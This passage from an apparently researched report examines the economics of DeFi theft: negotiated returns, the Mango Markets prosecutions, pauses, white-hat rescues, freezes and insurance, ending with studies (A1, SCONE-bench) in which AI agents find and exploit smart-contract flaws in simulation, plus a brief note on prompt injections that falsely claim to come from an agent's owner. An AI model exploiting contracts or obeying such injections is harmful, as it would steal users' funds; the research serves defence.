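A reward also buys less if the developer can't fully fix the flaw. Developers can remove a faulty calculation from a smart contract by correcting the code, but a model trained to ignore one deceptive text may still fall for a slightly different one. A programme that paid for every variation could spend a lot without making agents much safer. It might do better to reserve its large rewards for attacks that get around a spending limit, because developers can fix those flaws in ordinary code.

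## Negotiated returns of stolen funds

In a negotiated return, a thief gives back part of the money stolen from a DeFi protocol and keeps the rest, usually in exchange for the protocol's promise not to pursue them. Both sides often call the thief's share a "white hat bounty", although the thief had no permission to take anything. Thieves have returned hundreds of millions of dollars this way since 2020, but this is a small fraction of what they stole. A settlement also doesn't rule out prosecution, and US prosecutors charged one trader despite his.

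### How a deal is made

The victim usually knows only the blockchain address that holds the stolen money, so it writes to that address. An Ethereum transaction has a data field that can hold ordinary text, and anyone can read the message and any reply. Derka, of the security company Quantstamp, recommends in Blockworks' *If you want your funds back, get inside the hacker’s mind* that victims also offer a channel that protects the thief's privacy.

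Victims normally offer to let the thief keep a share of the money, often about 10%, and set a deadline for returning the rest. The protocol Sentiment lost nearly $1 million on 4 April 2023. According to CertiK's *A Grey Area* (2023), it offered the thief $95,000 if the rest was returned by 08:00 UTC on 6 April, and promised not to take legal action. If the deadline passed, the bounty would go to anyone who could provide information about the thief. On 6 April Sentiment announced that it had recovered 90% of the money. Blockworks' *Bribing Hackers Seems to Work* reports that Sentiment then ended its investigation into the thief's identity.

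### Why a thief might accept

Once the theft has succeeded, its chance of success no longer matters. In the notation of the break-even model, a thief who keeps everything can expect *kV* − *qF*, with *V* now the amount stolen. A thief who accepts a deal keeps a share *s* of the loot and faces a lower chance of punishment, *r*. If the thief can spend all of that share, accepting is the better choice when

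(*q* − *r*) × *F* ≥ (*k* − *s*) × *V*

The left side is the expected punishment the thief avoids, and the right side is the spendable money they give up. Suppose a thief has stolen $1 million, could cash out 60% of it and may keep 10% under the deal. Accepting costs the thief $500,000. If the deal cuts the chance of punishment from 50% to 10%, the thief should accept only if the punishment is at least as bad as losing $1.25 million. If the thief could cash out only 20%, that threshold would fall to $250,000.

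Deals should therefore appeal most to thieves who have trouble spending the money or who fear identification. Hugh Brooks, CertiK's director of security operations, told Blockworks that an amateur would find it daunting to launder and spend almost $200 million. Derka writes that negotiations are more likely to succeed when the thief has left identifying traces, such as an internet address or the source of the cryptocurrency that paid the network fees.

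Some thieves may also want an excuse for stealing. David Schwed, chief operating officer of the security company Halborn, suggested to Blockworks that a thief who keeps a "bounty" can regard it as payment for exposing the flaw. Nobody has established how common each motive is, because most of the evidence is what thieves wrote to their victims and what security companies inferred.

### How much money comes back

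CertiK found 25 incidents between October 2020 and March 2023 in which the victims negotiated and got back some or all of their money. Thieves took about $1.35 billion in these incidents, returned about $992 million (73%) and kept $314.5 million (23%). Only four of the 25 protocols got everything back.

The 73% overstates the recovery rate across all thefts, because the sample leaves out every theft in which nothing came back. It also depends heavily on the theft of about $610 million from Poly Network, a bridge that recovered all but about $33 million. Without that incident, thieves returned about 56% of the money in the sample.

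CertiK's data suggest that roughly 9% of the money lost in all thefts was returned. CertiK's *Shifty Negotiations* (2023) puts the total returned by September 2023 at $997 million, and CertiK had by then recorded nearly $10.75 billion in losses since February 2020. Without Poly Network, the share drops to about 4%. The losses seem to include scams as well as hacks, so the rate for hacks alone was probably higher. The returns include some money that white hats recovered without any deal, so the share returned through negotiation was smaller. The estimate is also three years old.

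CertiK's growth rates imply that the number of incidents in which victims recovered some money rose from about one in 2020 to six in 2021, eleven in 2022 and seventeen in the first nine months of 2023. But the amount recovered fell sharply during 2023. In the first quarter, victims recovered about $188 million of $221.5 million (85%). From April to September, they recovered $11.5 million of $175 million (less than 7%).

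CertiK attributes the decline mainly to a weak cryptocurrency market, but two large thefts may explain most of it. Euler, which recovered nearly all of its money, accounts for $197 million of the first-quarter losses. Atomic Wallet, whose users lost $115 million and recovered $1.2 million, seems to account for about two-thirds of the later losses. The decline may be weak evidence of how willing the typical thief was to bargain.

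### Which messages get a reply

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Transactions*, examined text messages that people had sent between Ethereum accounts from July 2015 to February 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort victims' requests for stolen money by strategy:

| Strategy | What the sender does | Messages | Replies | Reply rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | Proposes a compromise, such as partial repayment | 485 | 95 | 19.6% |
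| Reward | Offers a bounty or a share of the funds | 245 | 39 | 15.9% |
| Plead | Describes personal hardship | 287 | 21 | 7.3% |
| Threaten | Warns of exposure or involves the authorities | 599 | 32 | 5.3% |

According to the paper's text, the analysis covers whether attackers returned the money, but the table counts replies. A reply could be a refusal or an insult, so these figures do not measure how often each strategy recovered money.

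Messages that offered the thief negotiation or a reward got replies about 18% of the time, compared with 6% for pleas and threats. That gap is too large to attribute to chance if the messages are independent of one another. The smaller differences, between negotiation and rewards and between pleas and threats, could easily be due to chance.

It is less clear that the wording caused the higher reply rate. Protocols can offer a reward more easily than individual victims can, and a thief may take a protocol more seriously. Victims may also propose a compromise to a thief who has already replied. And some thieves receive far more messages than they could answer. Xiong and colleagues note that the Bybit thieves' address received more than 4,100, many from strangers asking for a share.

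Xiong and colleagues suggest that threats fail because thieves see little chance of enforcement. This may be true of threats alone, but they did not test threats combined with offers, a combination that protocols such as Sentiment have used with some success.

### Deals that worked and deals that failed

Most of the well-documented offers were similar, but their results were very different:

| Victim | Date | Taken | Returned |
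|---|---|---|---|
| Poly Network | August 2021 | over $610 million | all but about $33 million |
| Euler | March 2023 | $197 million | all "recoverable" funds |
| Allbridge, first thief | April 2023 | about $573,000 | about $465,000 |
| Filda | April 2023 | $2 million | about $250,000 |
| Exactly | 2023 | $7.6 million | no reply to the offer |
| Renegade | May 2026 | about $209,000 | about $190,000 |

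The Poly Network thief must have had reasons besides money for returning the funds. The company wrote to the thief on the day of the theft and published an open letter, which warned that police in any country would treat the theft as a major economic crime. It also flattered the thief by saying it hoped people would remember the episode as the biggest white-hat hack in history. The thief denied any plan to launder the money and complained that Poly Network had turned people against them before they could respond. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, had frozen about $33 million of the stolen funds, and the thief asked whether returning other stablecoins would get that money unfrozen. Poly Network did not answer, and the first funds arrived the next day. The company later paid a bounty worth about $486,000, less than 0.1% of the amount stolen. The thief sent it back and asked Poly Network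 to share it among the victims.

Euler put more pressure on its thief. It offered the thief 10% of the stolen money and warned that it would otherwise pay $1 million for information about the thief. The thief moved about $1.78 million into Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, then opened talks but stopped replying. On 21 March, Euler announced the $1 million reward. Four days later, the thief began to return the money and apologized. Euler stopped accepting information about the thief once it had recovered what it could.

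The timing suggests fear of identification mattered. Rachel Lin, chief executive of the trading protocol SynFutures, told Blockworks that blockchain tracing had helped identify the alleged thief and force the return. The thief had contacted Euler before it announced the reward, so the money might have come back without the reward.

Renegade, a protocol that lets people trade without revealing their orders, made a much simpler deal. It asked the thief to return 90% of the funds and let them keep 10%. The thief agreed and claimed to have acted to protect DeFi users, according to MEXC's *Crypto Hacker Returns Majority of $209K Exploit in Rare Whitehat Resolution* (2026).

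Similar offers have failed elsewhere. Exactly, a lending protocol, offered $700,000, or about 9% of its loss, and got no reply. Filda recovered about an eighth of its money, and its thief kept the rest despite the offer of a bounty. Two thieves exploited the same flaw in Allbridge, a bridge. One returned about 81% of the money they had taken, and the other had not come forward when CertiK published its account. Since the protocol and the flaw were the same, the outcomes probably differed because of something about the thieves.

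The usual offer also has little appeal to a thief with other aims. After the theft of about $48 million from KyberSwap, a decentralized exchange, in 2023, the thief proposed to return 50% to users and told them this was more than they deserved. Derka cites this as an example of a thief who wanted to make a statement. The person who took $50 million from the protocol Cashio repaid investors whose accounts held less than $100,000 and said the rest would go to charity.

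Thieves who work for a government rarely bargain. Brooks told Blockworks that professional hacking groups seldom return anything, and Derka writes that organized groups usually don't even reply. Neither supports this opinion with a count, but the model predicts the same behavior. For a thief who doesn't fear punishment, the left side of the inequality is zero, so they should accept only a deal that lets them keep more than they could cash out. If TRM Labs is right about North Korea's share of the losses in the first half of 2026, most of the money stolen in that period probably could not have been recovered with a normal offer.

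### Mango Markets and the limits of a promise

A thief's willingness to bargain depends partly on how far the thief can rely on the protocol's promise. The case of Mango Markets, a DeFi protocol for trading and borrowing, is the best test so far because the trader who took the funds, Avraham Eisenberg, was publicly known and had a formal agreement with the protocol.

In October 2022 Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of Mango's token, MNGO, from $0.04 to as much as $0.91. Mango accepted the token as collateral at the inflated price and let him borrow about $114 million in other cryptocurrency. He called this a legal trading strategy and offered to return $67 million if Mango would not press for criminal charges, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up*. Mango's token holders voted to accept, which left him with $47 million, about 41% of what he had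 taken.

Despite the vote, by February 2023 Eisenberg was facing criminal charges and lawsuits from two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, according to Bloomberg News' *Accused Mango Labs Crypto Scammer Seeks to Keep Disputed Funds* (2023).

Mango Labs, the company behind the protocol, also challenged the deal. In January 2023 it sued Eisenberg for the remaining $47 million, arguing that he had forced the token holders to settle "under duress", according to CryptoSlate's *Mango Markets exploiter slammed with new lawsuit*. Eisenberg replied that he had done what the settlement required. Law360's *Mango Labs, LLC v. Eisenberg* notes that a judge doubted that the deal was unenforceable and remarked that people settle fraud allegations all the time.

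A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the first two convictions and acquitted him of the third. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that prosecutors could still retry him on the first two charges.

The judge's reasons concerned where the alleged crimes took place, not the settlement. *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Venable, explains that prosecutors had to show that an essential part of each crime took place in the court's district. They pointed to staff in Manhattan who had helped an exchange's vendor detect the manipulation, and to an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried and failed to withdraw tokens. The judge ruled that neither was essential to the alleged crimes.

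For wire fraud, prosecutors also had to show that Eisenberg had made a material false statement. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge found that Mango had no terms of service and never required users to promise to repay what they borrowed. The software had measured the collateral's market value itself, so Eisenberg had not misstated it. In their appeal brief of December 2025, prosecutors replied that the word "borrow" implies repayment, that Mango's user guide described borrowers' obligations, and that the software was no different in principle from a program a bank uses to approve loans.

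The appeal appears to be undecided. In mid-November, *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) still described the charges as overturned. In January 2026 Eisenberg also brought a contract case against Mango Labs in Wyoming (Law360, *Eisenberg v. Mango Labs LLC et al*, 2026). He is serving a four-year sentence for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested him over Mango.

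The case shows that a protocol can give up its own claims, stop its investigation and decline to ask for charges, but it cannot prevent US prosecutors from bringing them. Its promise may not bind individual users either. The law firm McMillan asks whether a vote by token holders can take away a victim's right to sue, especially if the attacker can vote with the stolen tokens. It adds that courts often refuse to enforce agreements not to report a crime. In the notation above, *r* can be well above zero even if the protocol keeps its word. An anonymous thief may benefit more from a promise to end the investigation than from a legal release.

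A second ruling has since followed reasoning similar to that of the Mango acquittal. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who made about $25 million in 12 seconds by exploiting automated trading bots on Ethereum. Toon reports that she found no false statement that could support a fraud conviction and described Ethereum as a highly adversarial environment with no terms of use. She did not decide whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke other laws. In another case, however, Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that a Manhattan jury took only about two hours to convict a man of fraud and money laundering.

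These rulings could also matter for attacks on AI agents. A prompt injection often contains a false statement, such as a claim to come from the agent's owner, so it may fit the usual idea of fraud better than Eisenberg's trades did. Both judges gave weight to the lack of terms of use. A company that provides wallets for agents could publish terms that forbid deceiving the agents, but they might not bind a stranger who never agreed to them.

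### Do deals encourage theft?

Critics argue that negotiated returns reward theft and weaken the bounties that protocols offer in advance. The size of the payments supports this argument, because many advance bounties are capped and offers to thieves often are not. For a flaw that endangered $197 million, the amount Euler lost, a programme with a $1 million cap would pay an honest finder $1 million, while a thief who took the money and accepted a 10% deal would keep $19.7 million. The thief takes a much greater legal risk, but might think it worthwhile if they expect the protocol to bargain.

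The possibility of a deal also reduces what thieves can expect to lose if they are traced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief takes $100,000 and has an even chance of escaping with $60,000 in spendable money. Otherwise investigators trace the funds, the thief can spend none of them, and there is a 50% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $200,000. The average result of the theft is a $20,000 loss. If a traced thief can instead keep 10% of the stolen funds under a deal that cuts the chance of punishment to 10%, the average result becomes a $25,000 gain. Only $5,000 of the $45,000 improvement comes from the thief's share, and the other $40,000 comes from leniency. A promise of immunity could therefore encourage theft more than the payment does, though less so if thieves have learned from the Mango case to doubt such promises.

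The main argument for deals is that victims recover more of their money. CertiK concluded in its first report that negotiating was in projects' interest because thieves had returned almost 75% of the stolen funds. Its sample excluded offers that recovered nothing, so it cannot support that conclusion, and CertiK said in its second report that the approach seemed to have become less effective later in 2023. But a victim doesn't need a 73% success rate to justify an offer, because it cannot reverse the theft on the blockchain, sending a message costs very little, and it gives up its 10% only if the thief returns the other 90%.

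Both arguments can be right, because a deal benefits the protocol that makes it, while much of the harm falls on others. Each successful deal gives future thieves more reason to expect one. A protocol could announce that it will never offer a thief more than the bounty it set in advance, but after a large theft it would have a strong incentive to break that commitment, and its users would probably want it to.

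Nobody has measured how many thefts the prospect of a deal has caused. The number of returns grew up to 2023, but this could reflect more thefts, more victims willing to negotiate, or more thieves who planned to bargain from the start. The prospect of a deal should have little effect on state-backed thieves, who rarely bargain and have other reasons to steal. It is more likely to tempt amateurs, and researchers who are undecided between reporting a flaw and exploiting it.

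A single victim has a strong case for making an offer, but whether such deals are good for DeFi as a whole depends on their terms. A deal like Mango's, which let the attacker keep 41% of the money and included a promise not to seek charges, is much harder to defend than one that pays no more than the advance bounty. Protocols could reduce this conflict between the victim's interests and DeFi's by raising the caps on their advance bounties, so that someone who finds a flaw has less to gain by stealing first.

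## Emergency response: pauses, rescues, freezes and insurance

Unlike bargaining, emergency measures don't need the thief's consent, but most work only while someone else can still block or move the money. A protocol can pause its contracts, and white-hat hackers can move the remaining funds to safety. Token issuers or a blockchain's operators can sometimes freeze what the thief has already taken. Insurance can later repay part of the loss.

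### The Cetus theft by the clock

The theft of $223 million from Cetus, the exchange on the Sui blockchain, on 22 May 2025 shows how little time there can be. Coinlive gives a timeline, which implies that the theft began at about 10:00 UTC:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| about 10:00 | The theft begins |
| about 10:20 | Some monitoring systems raise an alarm |
| 10:40 | Cetus's own monitoring detects abnormal activity |
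| 10:53 | Cetus confirms the cause and warns other projects on Sui |
| 10:57 | Cetus closes its main pools |
| 11:20 | Cetus suspends all related contracts |

iTiger's *Cetus DEX releases post-mortem, outlines recovery plan following $223M exploit* has a more flattering version, in which the team noticed strange activity within ten minutes. In both accounts the thief had taken a large sum before Cetus stopped trading. About $60 million then left for Ethereum. The other $162 million stayed on Sui, where the validators, who run the computers that process transactions, refused to let the thief move it.

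Other thefts leave defenders much more or much less time. Drift's attackers took $285 million in 128 seconds, according to rekt.news, while the Ronin bridge theft went undetected for six days. In 56% of the attacks that Zhou and colleagues studied, the thief's preparations were visible on the blockchain some time before the theft, so a defender who recognized them could have acted before any money moved.

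### How quickly protocols pause

A pause function lets designated people, or an automatic monitor, stop some or all of a contract's operations. Of the 183 victims in Zhou and colleagues' data for 2018 to 2022, 87 had one. Many used it late or not at all:

| Time from the start of the attack to the pause | Protocols |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 1 |
| 1 to 6 hours | 24 |
| 6 to 12 hours | 11 |
| 12 to 24 hours | 7 |
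| 24 to 48 hours | 8 |
| No pause within 48 hours | 36 |

Only 29% of the protocols that could pause did so within six hours. Zhou and colleagues suggest that most teams had no tools to detect an attack in progress.

Newer figures look far better. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) verified the timing of 52 emergency interventions, including freezes as well as pauses. The median time to contain an attack was about 30 minutes when a few key holders could act and 60 to 90 minutes when a council had to decide, while votes took days or weeks.

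Much of this apparent improvement may come from differences in method. Zhou and colleagues measured response time from the start of the attack, but Elem and Talmon measured it from the first credible alert. By Coinlive's timeline, Cetus closed its main pools 57 minutes after the theft began but only 17 minutes after its own alert. The newer sample also includes only cases where somebody intervened, so it leaves out failures like those of the 36 protocols that never paused in time. In Elem and Talmon's wider dataset, 601 attacks were of a kind that an emergency measure could have addressed, but somebody used one in only 130 of them.

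Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Efficiency & Success*, a website based on the same 601 cases, reports that interventions within an hour of detection saved an average of 82.5% of the money at risk. The average fell to 38.1% for interventions that took one to 24 hours and to 10.9% for later ones. Speed surely helps, but it may not explain the whole difference, because well-prepared protocols probably respond faster and also have other limits on their losses. The site's numbers also conflict with the paper's. It gives a median of four hours for councils and counts 157 successful interventions, more than the paper's total for all interventions.

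Although key holders were the fastest group in the paper's 52 cases, they saved the smallest share of the money at risk, averaging 38%, compared with 54% for councils and 88% for votes. But there were only five votes, and some of them recovered money that somebody else had already frozen.

#### Who should be able to pause

Giving a few people the power to pause has a cost even if they never use it, because users have to trust them. Elem and Talmon include this in a simple model. For a single type of attack, the expected cost of an emergency arrangement is

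*G* + *a* × (*T* × *D* + *S*)

*G* is the ongoing cost of concentrated power, *a* is the chance of an attack, *T* is the time needed to contain it, *D* is the loss per minute, and *S* is the disruption the intervention causes everyone else.

Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of happening in a given year and drains $200,000 a minute. A thief would take $6 million if key holders needed 30 minutes to stop the attack, and $15 million if a council needed 75 minutes. Using the key holders would therefore save an average of $450,000 a year (5% of the $9 million difference). If *S* is the same for both, the protocol should choose the council only if sharing the power more widely is worth more than $450,000 a year to its users. Elem and Talmon warn that nobody can measure *G* or *S* with much confidence, so the model is more useful for organizing the decision than for making it.

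The model also assumes that losses grow steadily. If a thief can empty the protocol in 128 seconds, a response after 30 minutes is as useless as one after 75. Some protocols therefore try to block bad transactions before they take effect. Linea, a blockchain that works on top of Ethereum, added the Credible Layer in January 2026. A protocol's developers write rules for what must never happen, such as a healthy loan becoming eligible for forced sale within one transaction, and the network drops any transaction that would break them. This works however fast the attack is, but only against outcomes that the developers thought to forbid.

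Attackers can also gain control of emergency powers. Drift's attackers used the administrative control they had gained to raise the protocol's withdrawal caps. A key that can only stop a contract is less dangerous, since someone who steals it can cause disruption but can't take the deposits. The lending protocol Liqwid gave its core team a single-signature switch meant to halt part of its system within 5 to 15 minutes. A separate group of signers can also order a pause.

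Some developers reassure users by letting their power to pause expire. Balancer did this, and by November 2025 it could pause only its newer pools. Elem and Talmon recommend that such powers expire only after the code has passed specific security tests, not on a fixed date.

### Rescues by white hats

If a protocol can't pause in time, a white hat may be able to take the money before a thief does and give it back. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a nonprofit, points out that the rescuer has to use the same flaw as the thief. A prosecutor could see this as computer fraud, and holding the funds afterwards could look like unauthorized possession.

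SEAL runs SEAL 911, a free emergency line on Telegram that connects victims with volunteer security specialists at any hour. Sam, the researcher behind the line, said in a post quoted by Blockworks that the hardest part of reporting a flaw is finding the right person to talk to. Mahasenan (2026), in *Crypto security group SEAL handles surge in exploits in 2025*, reports that SEAL handled more than 1,800 support tickets in 2025 and managed over 125 "war rooms", in which responders work together on an attack as it happens. SEAL triaged 60 incidents in one week of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SEAL Tally Covers 60 Incidents; Four Protocol-Compromise Reports Involved $3.87 Million*. That pace would mean about 3,100 incidents a year, though SEAL may not count incidents and tickets the same way.

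#### The Safe Harbor agreement

SEAL also wrote a standard agreement, Safe Harbor, that gives white hats permission in advance. Security Alliance's *SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor* traces the idea to the 2022 theft from the Nomad bridge, which lost over $190 million in a few hours while some white hats held back because they feared legal trouble. A protocol that adopts the agreement makes a public offer to anyone who follows the terms, so it doesn't need to know or approve the rescuer.

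The permission applies only when an attack is under way or imminent. A white hat who finds a flaw that nobody is exploiting must report it in the usual way. Rescuers must return the money within 72 hours, and under the standard terms they earn 10% of what they recover, up to $1 million. Protocols can set other limits. Euler, for example, caps the reward at $2.5 million and requires rescuers to prove their identity.

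A dishonest finder might start an attack from one account and "rescue" the money with another. The agreement excludes anyone involved in the original attack, but a protocol may not know that one person controls both accounts. SEAL therefore advises protocols to set the maximum rescue reward no higher than the maximum bug bounty. This cap doesn't fully remove the temptation. If a programme's maximum is $1 million but it pays only $50,000 for a particular report, staging a $10 million rescue could still bring in $1 million, 20 times as much.

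Like a deal struck after a theft, the agreement can't bind prosecutors. But it may protect a rescuer better, because permission given beforehand supports the argument that the access was authorized. SEAL also has a fund that pays eligible researchers' legal fees.

Adoption has grown quickly. SEAL reported that protocols with $7 billion in deposits had joined after the first year, and Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor* now lists 33 adopters with over $60 billion in assets. Actual rescues have been much smaller than the amount the offer covers.

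#### How much rescuers have saved

The clearest case of white hats using Safe Harbor is the Balancer theft. In a proposal to its token holders, Balancer lists six rescuers who returned about $3.86 million:

| Rescuer | Blockchain | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Polygon | $2,681,321 |
| BitFinding, a security company | Ethereum | $963,832 |
| Anonymous | Base | $161,274 |
| Three unidentified rescuers | Arbitrum | $49,025 in total |

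Under the 10% rule, the first three would earn about $381,000 between them. The other three gave up their rewards by not identifying themselves. It is unclear whether Balancer has paid anyone, because the governance tracker Goverland lists the vote on Xeonus and 0xDanko's *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks* as failed. If white hats wait a long time for rewards that the agreement describes as automatic, fewer may attempt rescues next time.

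Balancer and the security company Certora saved another $4.1 million from pools that thieves had not yet reached. Safe Harbor did not cover this rescue because Certora already worked for Balancer.

Security Alliance's *Whitehat Rescues* lists 24 rescues since April 2022, worth $77.7 million in total. Nomad accounts for $33 million of this, so some white hats did act there despite the legal risk. The median rescue saved about $800,000. Rescues in 2025 saved $21 million, about 3% of what Immunefi says thieves took from DeFi protocols that year.

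SEAL's list is probably incomplete. *BACKRUNNER* (Shou, Ke and colleagues, 2024) reported that its automated system had rescued $11.2 million in 28 incidents within two months, more incidents than SEAL lists for four years. The paper also found that 141 of 158 recent attack transactions could get past earlier automated defences, mostly because attackers had begun submitting them privately. Bots that did intercept attacks often had to outbid one another, and more than 30% of the money they rescued went on fees.

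### Freezing stolen funds

Once a thief has the money, the remaining option is to stop them from moving it. Stablecoin issuers can freeze their own tokens, and the validators of some blockchains can agree to reject transactions from a thief's address. The results vary widely:

| Theft | Who froze the funds | Amount held | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poly Network, 2021 | Tether, a stablecoin issuer | about $33 million of $610 million | within about a day |
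| Cetus, 2025 | Sui's validators | about $162 million of $223 million | after about $60 million had left Sui |
| Balancer, 2025 (funds on the Sonic blockchain) | Sonic Labs | about a fifth of the funds there | within two hours |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | Arbitrum's security council | about $71 million of $292 million | three days |

An issuer can freeze only its own token, so a thief can escape by exchanging it for something else. Validators can freeze any token on their blockchain but can't reach money that has moved to another one. In the KelpDAO case, the council used identifying information from law enforcement to freeze 30,766 ether. Rekt.news calls this an exception, since most of the money had moved before anyone with the power to stop it agreed to act.

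A fast freeze can still fail. Sonic Labs blocked ordinary transfers from the thief's address, but the thief had another way to authorize payments and got away with 78.5% of the funds.

The issuer of a token can sometimes go further and replace stolen tokens. After the Balancer theft, the protocol StakeWise destroyed its own tokens in the thief's wallet and issued new ones to an account that its community controlled. This recovered $20.7 million, over five times as much as the six white hats returned. The StakeWise team then asked token holders to vote on whether to give up this power.

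Validators can also stop an entire blockchain. BNB Chain's validators did this during a $570 million bridge attack in 2022, which limited the theft but also cut off uninvolved users. Freezing particular addresses is far less disruptive. After an attack on the Flow blockchain in December 2025, the restrictions affected only 1,060 addresses, less than 0.01% of the total.

#### Is a power to freeze a power to seize?

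Many DeFi users chose blockchains because nobody could block their payments. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* reports that Sui's validators froze the Cetus funds by changing a configuration file, without a vote. David Rodriguez of Blockworks Advisory called it a "slippery slope" to censor transactions because of a flaw in one application. Others warned that regulators could later demand that validators freeze other users' funds. Marc Zeller, who leads governance work at the lending protocol Aave, said Aave would never launch on Sui.

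The Sui Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, replied that neither it nor Mysten Labs, the company whose founders helped create Sui, can block addresses or control validators. Critics were not convinced, because validators needed a stake of 30 million SUI, the blockchain's own token, then worth about $114 million. This requirement could make it hard for validators to ignore a strong suggestion from the foundation.

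The freeze became a seizure within about a week. Mysten Labs had proposed code to recover the money without the thief's signature but withdrew it within hours after users objected. Cetus then asked for a vote on a software upgrade that would do much the same thing. Validators with 90.9% of the stake approved it, according to the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025). The money went to an account that needed four of six signatures to move funds, held in trust for Cetus's users.

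The critics were right that the people who could freeze the money could also take it. But taking it required new code and a public vote, in which the foundation abstained. A blockchain could require such a vote for every seizure. The vote is a real safeguard if the validators are independent of one another, but a much weaker one if they usually follow the foundation.

Cetus was also an easy case, because hardly anyone disputed that the money was stolen. A vote would be harder to defend in a case like Mango's, where the trader claimed his trades were legal and a judge later acquitted him of fraud. Issuers also freeze money for reasons unrelated to DeFi thefts. Tether's largest freeze, in January 2026, blocked $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

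Elem and Talmon cite a survey in which the exchange Bybit found freezing functions in 16 of 166 blockchains and judged that another 19 could add them with minor changes. VeChain, one of the blockchains listed, objected that its community had voted for the blocklist and that no single administrator controlled it. Elem and Talmon suggest that, before any theft occurs, every blockchain publish its criteria for intervening, so that validators don't have to invent them while a victim is asking for help.

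### Insurance

Insurance spreads whatever loss remains. A depositor or a protocol pays a premium, and a company or a pool of investors promises to pay if a specified event occurs. A policy that covered only flaws in smart contracts would exclude stolen keys and deceived staff, which caused about 44% of the losses in Beyer's data.

DeFi thefts are difficult to insure because many protocols can fail at once. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 50 protocols, and each has a 2% chance a year of a total loss. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the thefts are independent, $40 million is enough to pay every claim in more than 99% of years. But if all 50 protocols use the same faulty code and would be robbed together, the insurer has a 2% chance each year of owing $500 million.

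The expected claims are the same in both cases, but the second insurer needs far more money in reserve. If its investors want 10% a year on that reserve, the premium would have to be about 12% of the amount covered, compared with 2.8% for independent thefts. A depositor who earns 5% a year would not pay 12% for cover. The Balancer theft suggests the second case is realistic.

Past losses are also a poor basis for setting premiums because a few very large thefts make up most of them. In Elem and Talmon's 601 cases, fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses, and one more theft on the scale of KelpDAO could change the average considerably.

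Pauses and withdrawal limits could make insurance cheaper by reducing the largest claims. In the example with shared code, limiting thieves to a fifth of each protocol's deposits would cut the worst case from $500 million to $100 million and the premium from 12% to about 2.4%.

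## Experiments in which AI agents exploit smart contracts

AI agents could change the cost of attacks, which insurers and protocols assume is roughly stable when they plan from past losses. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether an agent can find a flaw in a smart contract and write a working attack by itself, using simulated blockchains so that nobody loses real money.

Cheap automated search lowers the break-even value, so agents with smaller balances become worth attacking. Most agents seem to hold little money, which may have been a large part of their protection. The tests cover flaws in code, so the results apply most directly to the contracts that hold an agent's money or enforce its spending limit. An attacker would compare the cost of a search with the combined balance of all the wallets that run the same code.

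### A1 and the tenfold gap

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built a system called A1 that equips an ordinary language model to attack smart contracts. The model reads a contract's code, writes an attack, runs it on a copy of the blockchain from just before a real theft, and uses the result to improve its next attempt, with a limit of five attempts. Six models each tried twice to reproduce each of 36 past thefts, and at least one model succeeded on 26 of them. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 39 of 72 runs (54%) at an average cost of $3.59. The paper also reports an 88.5% success rate for o3-pro, but that figure counts a theft as reproduced if either run worked and excludes the ten that no model reproduced.

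A1 is best known for the estimate that attackers break even when $6,000 is at risk, while defenders need $60,000. The estimate assumes that an attacker and a defender both use A1 to scan every new contract. Each scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw, and each side finds the flaw first half the time. An attacker who finds it first takes the full value at risk, *V*, so a scan earns 0.001 × ½ × *V* on average, which covers the $3 cost when *V* is $6,000. A defender who finds it first receives a bounty of only 10% of *V*, so *V* must be ten times as large for the defender to break even.

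The gap comes entirely from the 10% bounty, since both sides use the same tool at the same price. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Assumptions | Attacker breaks even at | Bounty hunter breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Bounty of 50% | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Thief can cash out only 60% | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Thief can cash out only 60% and expects punishment worth $10,000 per theft | about $27,000 | $60,000 |
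| One contract in 10,000 has a flaw | $60,000 | $600,000 |

A protocol gains much more from scanning its own contract than a bounty hunter would, because it stands to lose all of *V*. If it scans before launch, it doesn't have to find flaws before anyone else does. A $3 scan is then worth its cost when more than $3,000 is at risk, provided thieves would otherwise have exploited any flaw it finds. The $60,000 figure is a good reason to doubt that bounty hunters will scan small contracts, but it doesn't mean that defence costs ten times as much as attack.

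Protocols would often have had time for a scan after launch too. Among the flaws whose age Gervais and Zhou could measure, half had existed for more than 24 days before the theft. According to the paper's abstract, the chance of finding a flaw before the thief strikes falls from 86–89% to 6–21% if the scan starts a week late. However, only the first range is conditional on the scan succeeding. Without that condition, o3-pro's chance falls from 46.5% to 21%.

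### SCONE-bench and a scan of 2,849 contracts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project run by Anthropic and the research programme MATS, built a larger test, SCONE-bench, from 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Agents had an hour to attack each contract in simulation. Ten models, with eight tries each, together exploited 207 of the contracts (51%). The models may have read about some of these thefts in training, so the researchers also looked at 34 contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Three models exploited 19 of those and took $4.6 million in simulated money.

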